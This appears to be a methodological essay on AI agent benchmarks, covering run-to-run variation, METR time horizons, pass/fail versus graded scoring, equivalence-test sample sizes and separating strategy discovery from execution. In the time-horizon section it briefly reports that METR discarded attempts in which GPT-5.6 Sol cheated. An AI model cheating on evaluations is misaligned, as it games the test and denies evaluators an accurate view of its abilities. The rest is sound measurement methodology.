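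Their remedy is to stop the agent periodically, start four copies with the same files but an empty conversation, and continue with the one that scores best. This averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 13 tasks, compared with 0.47 for one long run and 0.54 for the best of four shorter runs with the same total budget. On the 11 less expensive tasks, clearing the conversation without making copies raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55. Past conversation may therefore help keep an agent on its first strategy, which could explain why Opus carried on when Lim and colleagues asked it to reconsider mid-run. A fresh start doesn't guarantee a new idea. In one case that Cai and colleagues traced on the map, three of the four copies stayed where they were and the fourth moved to a different region.

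Cai and colleagues argue that variation between runs is greatest at the edge of an agent's ability, because every run succeeds on an easy task and every run fails on one that is far too hard. They tested this on MAX-3-SAT, a logic problem whose size they could adjust. Each problem has a set of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions. Each condition specifies a value for each of three variables and is met if at least one of them has its specified value. The aim is to meet as many conditions as possible.

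Random choices leave one condition in eight unmet. With six conditions per variable, as here, that is 750 out of 6,000 for a problem with 1,000 variables. Cai and colleagues scored each run by how much of the distance from random choice to a strong conventional solver it covered:

h = (u_random − u_agent) / (u_random − u_solver)

Here u is the number of unmet conditions. If the solver left 150 unmet and the agent left 450, h would be (750 − 450) / (750 − 150) = 0.5. Three Qwen3.5 models attempted problems with 10 to 100,000 variables, and each model had 8 to 32 runs at each size. The spread between runs was small when the average h was near 0 or 1, and in a fitted curve it peaked at an average h of 0.497.

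Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because scores between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation as high as 0.5 when they average 0.5, but no higher than 0.3 when they average 0.9. The result is still informative, since every run could have scored exactly 0.5, with no spread. Cai and colleagues also suggest that the variation comes from runs exploring different idea basins. The logic problem doesn't show this, because an agent that finds a working method half the time and always executes it correctly has the same spread as one that always finds it and executes it correctly half the time.

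Variation in scores between runs is therefore better evidence of where an agent's limit lies than of whether that limit is in finding a strategy or executing it. To tell which it is, a researcher would have to read the runs and check whether those with similar methods had similar scores. If they did, the choice of method would probably explain most of the variation.

### What human completion time measures

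METR's time horizons use a single measure of difficulty, the time a human expert needs, instead of adjustable settings. A task can take an expert longer because it involves more work, because it is harder to figure out what to do, or both.

A person who corrects file names by hand at 18 seconds each would need 3 minutes for 10 files, 30 minutes for 100, and 5 hours for 1,000. All three jobs are about equally hard for an agent that writes a script. In another five-hour job, the person might spend nearly all the time working out an obscure rule and only a few minutes applying it. The two five-hour jobs would be equally difficult by METR's measure.

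Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to examine how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. METR's standard analysis assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so every tenfold increase in time adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian let the data determine the shape of the curve. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost linearly outside that range. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

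Fithian's curve would have this flat stretch if extra length mostly added routine work in tasks of up to 30 minutes and more to figure out in longer ones. But the curve relates difficulty only to time, and the 2-minute and 30-minute tasks may also differ in subject or in how clearly they state the goal. Researchers could test the explanation by giving half of the human testers the method. If these testers took almost as long as the others to finish a task, its length would come mainly from execution.

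*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of METR's latest update, which includes longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remained weaker on tasks that call for judgment than on coding. In one task, the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. This suggests that the time a task takes people doesn't capture everything that makes it hard for AI systems. The missing factor may be how the work is checked rather than its novelty, because people graded those evaluations, while a program can check most coding tasks, and models get far more training on work that a program can check. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*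 similarly objects that benchmarks of AI research are too limited to narrow, verifiable tasks.

The way METR calculates human times may also hide how hard a strategy is to discover. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR averages only the successful attempts at a task. If half the testers find the trick to a task and finish in an hour, while the other half give up, the recorded time is one hour, the same as for a routine job that everybody finishes in an hour. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the time horizons rose by 28% to 47%, though the estimated rate of progress barely changed.

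These problems are worst for the longest tasks. Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR has few of these tasks and more often has to estimate than measure how long they take humans. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) also had to discard attempts in which the model cheated, which left no data for several informative long tasks. The resulting time horizon was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

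## What can be concluded when a difficulty setting has no effect

Human completion time mixes several kinds of difficulty, but a designer who can set the number of files directly does not have to rely on it. If the designer raises that number from 10 to 1,000 and the score stays the same, at least eight explanations are possible, and each needs its own check.

| Explanation | Example from the file task | Check |
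|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The agent scores 98% at both sizes | Make the task much larger, or test a weaker agent |
| Floor | The agent scores 1% at both sizes | Supply the rule, and run a scripted policy |
| Narrow range | The designer tried only 40 and 60 files | Spread the values over a factor of 100 |
| Too few runs | 18 of 20 runs succeed at each size | Choose a margin and work out how many runs it needs |
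| No change in the required work | The extra files already have correct names | Count the renames that a correct solution needs |
| A script absorbs the setting | One script corrects every name | Read the logs, and take away the command line |
| Memorised solution | The agent saw the rule in training | Write new rules of the same complexity |
| Pass/fail scoring | One wrong name and 300 wrong names both count as failure | Report the share of correct names, the time and the cost |

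Several of these explanations can be true at once. An agent might score near the ceiling because it uses a script, and the designer might also have run it too few times to notice a small decline. The range of difficulty tested is easy to overlook. In the mazes, path length explained far less of the variation when the designers kept only mazes with short paths.

### Checking the tasks

Scores near zero are easy to misread because designers often run few attempts at the hardest level. *VAST* (2026), a benchmark in which agents exploit software vulnerabilities, cautions that 0 successes in 4 attempts can result from unclear tasks or tight budgets. Bad luck can also produce this result, since an agent that succeeds half the time will fail four times in a row about 6% of the time. Giving agents the method shows whether they could have scored at all. In *VAST*, they succeeded in 12 of 90 attempts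 without guidance, 14 with a generic hint and 76 with a full guide.

A floor can also be well above zero. Guessing on four-option questions yields 25%, so a weak model's accuracy can't fall much further as the questions get harder. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, encountered this problem with 1,000 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Weaker models seemed less sensitive to how much reasoning a science or mathematics question required. But when Paquin and Jain simulated models without this difference in sensitivity, guessing alone produced an equally strong pattern. In an agent benchmark, the designer can find the floor by submitting the task untouched and measuring how often it passes.

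Sometimes the setting doesn't track difficulty. In *OCTAVE* (2026), models build browser games that must meet a list of requirements, each with an assigned difficulty score. Across 1,800 requirements, the rank correlation between this score and the average pass rate of 11 models was only −0.12, whereas a perfect difficulty score would have a correlation of −1.

In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) instead started from measured difficulty, adjusting the settings of 15 types of puzzle until a reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved about 75% of the easy ones, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones. In 7 of the 15 types, the most obvious measure of size did not grow from easy to hard. In one type, the model had to follow a chain of family relations and name the relative in Korean. The chain shrank from four or five steps in the easy version to two or three in the hard version,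 yet accuracy fell from 77% to 31%. The hard version also had much more distracting dialogue and needed finer distinctions between Korean words, so chain length may still matter when nothing else changes.

The order of the levels mostly carried over to other models, with accuracy falling from easy to hard in 255 of 300 model-task pairs. This kind of calibration ensures that the levels differ in difficulty for the reference model, but it doesn't show why.

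Memorisation needs a different test. Kearns (2025) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that models can achieve unrealistic scores by memorising test data, and that changing only the names in arithmetic problems can shift their scores. In the file task, the designer needs new rules as well as new file names, and the new rules must be about as hard as the old ones. Choi and colleagues checked whether difficulty held for their generator by producing new puzzles for 24 combinations of task and level. The reference model's accuracy stayed within the target range for 20 of them.

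### What a pass/fail score hides

Most agent benchmarks record only whether a run passed. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) re-scored published runs to see how much information this loses. One source was ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which better solutions earn more points. The official score divides the ten best models into three statistically distinct groups. When a run instead counted as a pass if it reached the level of the median human contestant, the ten models were statistically tied. Nearly half of all runs had beaten that contestant, but a pass/fail score doesn't record by how much.

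Dong and colleagues found the same loss in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The tests for 18 of its 89 tasks measure a quantity, such as running time, compare it with a threshold and discard it. They re-ran 13 of these tasks with four models and kept the measurements. Three of the models tied on the number of passes. In a task about speeding up portfolio calculations, all their runs passed, but Claude Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9-fold and the other two models' was 1.3-fold.

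Raising the pass mark on the same tasks doesn't solve the problem. When Dong and colleagues moved the mark on ALE-Bench up to the contest winner's level, it separated the newest models into two groups but gave 89% of the earlier models a zero on every task. They recommend a graded score instead:

score = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

J is the measured quantity, J_base is a baseline and J_ref is a strong human or expert result. The score can't go below 0 or above 3, and an invalid solution gets 0. If the baseline speed is 1 and the expert's is 2, a solution that runs at speed 4 scores 2 and one that runs at speed 8 scores 3. A pass/fail test against the expert would give both the same result.

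Graded scores help mainly when many runs exceed the pass mark. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass/fail scoring already separated the best models, and giving credit for how far a run exceeded the pass mark made the ranking less clear. Many tasks also have no underlying quantity from which to compute a graded score. Dong and colleagues found none in a sample of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

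These comparisons are between models, but a pass mark can hide the effect of a difficulty setting in the same way, and so can ignoring how much work the agents did. In *DetourBench* (2026), agents look up records and take actions in simulated workflows, and a solver finds the minimum number of steps for each task. All five models succeeded in every attempt at 8 of the 25 tasks, but their efficiency (the minimum number of steps divided by the number they took) still differed by 0.07 to 0.19. These differences were three to nine times the variation between repeated runs of the same model.

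A finer score can be less sensitive, however. Suppose an agent renames files one at a time and gets each one right 99% of the time. The average share of correct names stays at 99% at every folder size, but the chance that the whole folder is correct falls from 90% at 10 files to almost zero at 1,000. A designer who wants to measure performance on long tasks should report both the average share and the chance of a fully correct folder.

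### How many runs a flat line needs

Suppose the agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs at 10 files and again in 18 of 20 at 1,000. The observed difference is zero, and its standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 20 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 20) = 0.095

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 19 percentage points, so the two identical scores are compatible with a substantial decline in the true success rate. If that rate fell from 90% to 70%, an ordinary significance test with 20 runs at each size would miss the change more than half the time.

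Failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) makes this point about claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. In an audit of 16 such claims, none had a preset limit on how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

In an equivalence test, the designer first chooses a margin, such as 10 points, and then runs two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a fall of 10 points or more, and the other does the same for a rise. The designer can claim equivalence within the margin only if the data rule out both. At the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −10 and +10.

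If the true success rate is p at both sizes and the margin is m, the number of runs needed at each size is about

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / m²

The value 1.645 sets the 5% level, and 1.282 gives the whole procedure 80% power, meaning it confirms equivalence 80% of the time when there is truly no difference. With p = 0.9 and m = 0.1, the formula gives 155 runs at each size after rounding up. A worked example from UC Davis Health with the same margin but an 85% success rate gives 219.

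Singh uses a simpler version with 0.842 in place of 1.282. This would give 112 runs here, but both tests would then succeed only about 60% of the time, because either one can fail.

If the agent succeeds 90% of the time at both sizes, ruling out a 10-point fall takes 155 runs at each size. Reducing the margin to 5 points raises that to 617. If the success rate is 60% instead, the 10-point margin takes 412 runs. If the success rate truly falls by 3 points, from 90% to 87%, the 10-point margin takes about 260 runs, because the true decline is closer to the margin.

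Pairing can reduce the number of trials needed. The designer uses each hidden rule in both a small folder and a large one and compares the two results. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time and the results are independent, they would disagree for 18% of rules. If they disagree for only 10%, about 86 pairs are enough. Singh found that pairing reduced the number of trials required by a factor of about four in published comparisons of compressed models.

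Comparing pairs also reveals effects that cancel out. Singh found that in 128 of 145 comparisons where a compressed model and its original had identical accuracy, the two models answered different sets of questions correctly. In the file task, a larger folder might help the agent find some rules and make it fail on others, leaving the total unchanged. Agents also vary from run to run, so the designer would need repeated runs at one size to know how much disagreement to expect by chance.

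Repeated runs of the same task are less informative than runs of new tasks. If a designer tests 31 rules five times each, and the correlation between two attempts at the same rule is 0.5, the 155 runs provide only about as much information as 52 independent runs. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims equivalence within 5 points based on three runs per condition, but acknowledges that those runs differed only through server randomness and were not independent samples. It suggests comparing results problem by problem instead, which would use all 5,000 problems.

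It also helps to include a comparison that should show a difference. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used 635 items and a 5-point margin to show that one system was equivalent to GPT-5.2. With the same items and margin, it could not establish equivalence for a system built on GPT-4.1, so the test did not pass every system. In the file task, the comparison could be a run without the command line. If the experiment doesn't detect a drop at 1,000 files in that run either, the flat line in the original run is only weak evidence that the number of files has no effect.

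An equivalence test deals only with the problem of too few runs. It would still treat two scores as equivalent if both were 1% or both were 99%. Choi and colleagues used a 10-point margin, chosen in advance, to compare how models did on the same types of puzzle in English and Korean. They left out three models that scored below 3% overall, which would have appeared to do equally well in both languages because they failed almost everything.

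### Why successful discoverers are a biased sample

Looking only at runs in which the agent found the rule can give the wrong answer about how size affects execution, because size may also affect which rules the agent finds.

Suppose half the folders have tidy rules and half have rules with awkward exceptions. An agent that knows a tidy rule corrects the whole folder 95% of the time, regardless of the folder's size. If it knows an awkward rule, its success rate falls from 90% at 10 files to 50% at 1,000, because a larger folder contains more exceptions for its script to mishandle. The agent finds every rule at 10 files but only the tidy ones at 1,000.

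| Runs included | 10 files | 1,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| Only runs in which the agent found the rule | 0.925 | 0.95 |
| Runs in which the designer supplied the rule | 0.925 | 0.725 |
| All unaided runs | 0.925 | 0.475 |

*Share of runs that succeed, with equal numbers of tidy and awkward folders.*

Execution gets much worse with size, but it seems to improve slightly among the runs that found the rule, because the awkward folders have dropped out of that sample. Supplying the rule to randomly chosen runs brings those folders back into the sample.

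The same example shows a weakness in the D × E(n) model. At 1,000 files, the unaided score divided by the score with the rule is 0.475 / 0.725 = 0.66, although the agent finds only half the rules. The ratio is too high because the rules the agent finds are also the ones it applies well. The designer can correct for this by running each folder several times in both conditions and estimating D separately for each folder, as Hasan and colleagues did for mathematical problems. In this example, D is 1 for every tidy folder and 0 for every awkward one, so the average is 0.5.

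DetourBench has a similar problem because it measures efficiency only on successful runs. The models' success rates ranged from 58.7% to 96.0%, so the weakest model's efficiency is measured on fewer and probably easier tasks. The benchmark therefore reports efficiency together with the success rate.

### Crossing the settings

To tell the explanations apart, the designer can vary four things independently:

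- the number of files, 10 or 1,000;
- the rule, simple or complex;
- the information, with or without the rule in the prompt;
- the tools, a command line or a tool that renames one file per call.

This makes 16 conditions. Each rule should appear at both sizes with the same range of oddities, and the runs without the rule should receive a control hint. The designer also has to decide whether the agent's budget stays fixed or grows with the folder. A scripted policy should solve the task in every condition, to confirm that failures come from the agent.

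At 155 runs per condition, the full design needs 2,480 runs, or more if the scores are far from 90%. If each run cost the $5.28 that *Anchor* reported for GPT-5.5 in a coding harness, the total would be about $13,000. A cheaper first step would use only the complex rule and the command line, which leaves four conditions.

DetourBench shows that changing one thing at a time is practical. It tested four models on 40 pairs of problems. The two versions in each pair had the same records, actions and correct answer, and differed only in whether they included a sentence pointing the agent to a useful view of the records. Removing that sentence lowered the success rate by 41 points.

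The next table shows how to read some possible results with the complex rule. Each entry describes what happens to the score as the number of files rises from 10 to 1,000.

| No rule, command line | Rule supplied, command line | Rule supplied, one rename per call | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat at 38% | Flat at 95% | Falls from 99% to 37% | Finding the rule limits the score, and a script absorbs the extra files |
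| Flat at 38% | Flat at 40% | Falls | The agent ignored the rule, or its scripts fail for a reason unrelated to size |
| Flat at 40% | Falls from 95% to 60% | Falls | Extra files make the rule easier to find but harder to apply |
| Falls from 38% to 15% | Flat at 95% | Falls | Extra files make the rule harder to find |
| Falls from 38% to 15% | Falls from 95% to 38% | Falls | Extra files make the rule harder to apply |
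| Flat at 95% | Flat at 95% | Flat at 95% | The whole range is too easy for this agent |
| Flat near 0% | Flat near 0% | Flat near 0% | Something other than the rule blocks the agent, or the task is broken |

A designer who ran only the conditions in the left-hand column could not distinguish between the top three rows. In the third row, the line is flat because two large effects cancel out. The chance of finding the rule rises from about 0.42 (0.40/0.95) to 0.67 (0.40/0.60), while the chance of executing it falls from 0.95 to 0.60.

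If giving the agent the rule doesn't help, even though the agent tried to follow it, the designer can also give it a finished script. If the score then rises to nearly 100%, the agent had trouble turning the rule into working code.

Scores under the complex rule can also be compared with scores under the simple one. If the complex rule lowers the score only when the agent has to find it, the complex rule is harder to find. If it also lowers the score when the designer supplies the rule, it is harder to apply as well.

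These comparisons should use ratios, because a complex rule that halves the score at every folder size lowers it by fewer percentage points on large folders, where the score is already lower. A ratio that changes with folder size would be evidence that one of the settings affects both discovery and execution.

### What makes the items hard

Psychologists use this kind of evidence to study a test's construct representation, which concerns the mental processes, strategies and knowledge that people use to solve its items. Susan Embretson introduced the concept in 1983, and Yang and Embretson describe it in *Construct Validity and Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*. Researchers change features of the items and observe how performance changes. For example, a test meant to measure working memory should get harder as the items require people to keep more in mind.

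Embretson applied this approach to a reasoning test in a chapter of *Quantitative Psychology*, edited by Wiberg, Culpepper and colleagues (2019). Each item shows a grid of figures with one missing, and the person must find the figure that completes the pattern. Embretson scored every item on features such as the number of distinct objects and the memory load of the relationships between them. In a sample of 705 Air Force recruits, these features predicted the difficulty of 30 items well, and memory load had the largest effect. This is good evidence that the test measures the ability to find and keep track of relationships.

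Embretson's model treats an item's difficulty as a weighted sum of its features. For the file task, it might be

difficulty = a × log(number of files) + b × (conditions in the rule) + c

If the results show convincingly that the size setting has no effect, then a is close to zero for the agents, tools and range in the experiment. Size then doesn't contribute to the task's difficulty, so this result doesn't support a claim that the benchmark measures long work. If b is large, the score mainly reflects how well agents deal with complex rules, and the disclosure conditions show whether agents struggle to find those rules or to apply them.

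Yang and Embretson list two general threats to validity, and both can affect the file task. A test can leave out an important part of what it is supposed to measure, as when a ten-line script can complete a benchmark of long work. Its scores can also depend on something irrelevant, such as a token limit that stops the agent before it finishes.

Unlike the users of a human test, a benchmark's users can change how the test-taker works. A new harness with a command line may turn a slow manual job into a short programming exercise, and *a* would then fall even though the tasks were the same. A designer would have to repeat the experiment after each important change in tools.

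The features a designer thinks of may also explain very little of the difficulty. Paquin and Jain measured nine features of the wording of MMLU questions, including how much reasoning the questions seemed to require, and these explained only 3.6% of the variation in difficulty. A generator makes the problem easier because the designer can change one feature while keeping the others the same. But finding that rule complexity matters and size doesn't would not show what else makes the tasks hard.

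### Can a mixed benchmark still be useful?

Someone who only wants to know which agent to buy might object that the distinction between discovery and execution doesn't matter, because a benchmark that mixes them can still predict which agents will do well at real work. School exams also mix many abilities, and universities find them useful.

*Agent Psychometrics* (2026), by Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, provides evidence for this view. They predict whether an agent will solve a coding task from the task's description, reference solution, tests and surrounding code. They represent each agent by two numbers, one for the ability of its language model and one for its harness. Their predictions beat a simple baseline even on benchmarks they had not used to fit their model, and they did not need to know whether an agent would fail by choosing a bad approach or by making a mistake.

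A benchmark can still be useful for this kind of prediction when its difficulty setting has no effect. But a score can predict well without measuring the ability it is named after. Kearns found that when researchers used standard statistical methods to extract abilities from many benchmark scores, the extracted abilities mostly tracked the size of the language model. Larger models tend to be better at many things, so almost any reasonable test will predict performance on almost any other.

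The prediction is less reliable when the new work requires a different mix of abilities. Two agents could both score 36% on the file task when one applies the rule correctly 40% of the time and the other 90%. A company that puts its existing written naming policy in the prompt would see about 40% success from the first agent and 90% from the second, but it couldn't predict that difference from their equal benchmark scores.
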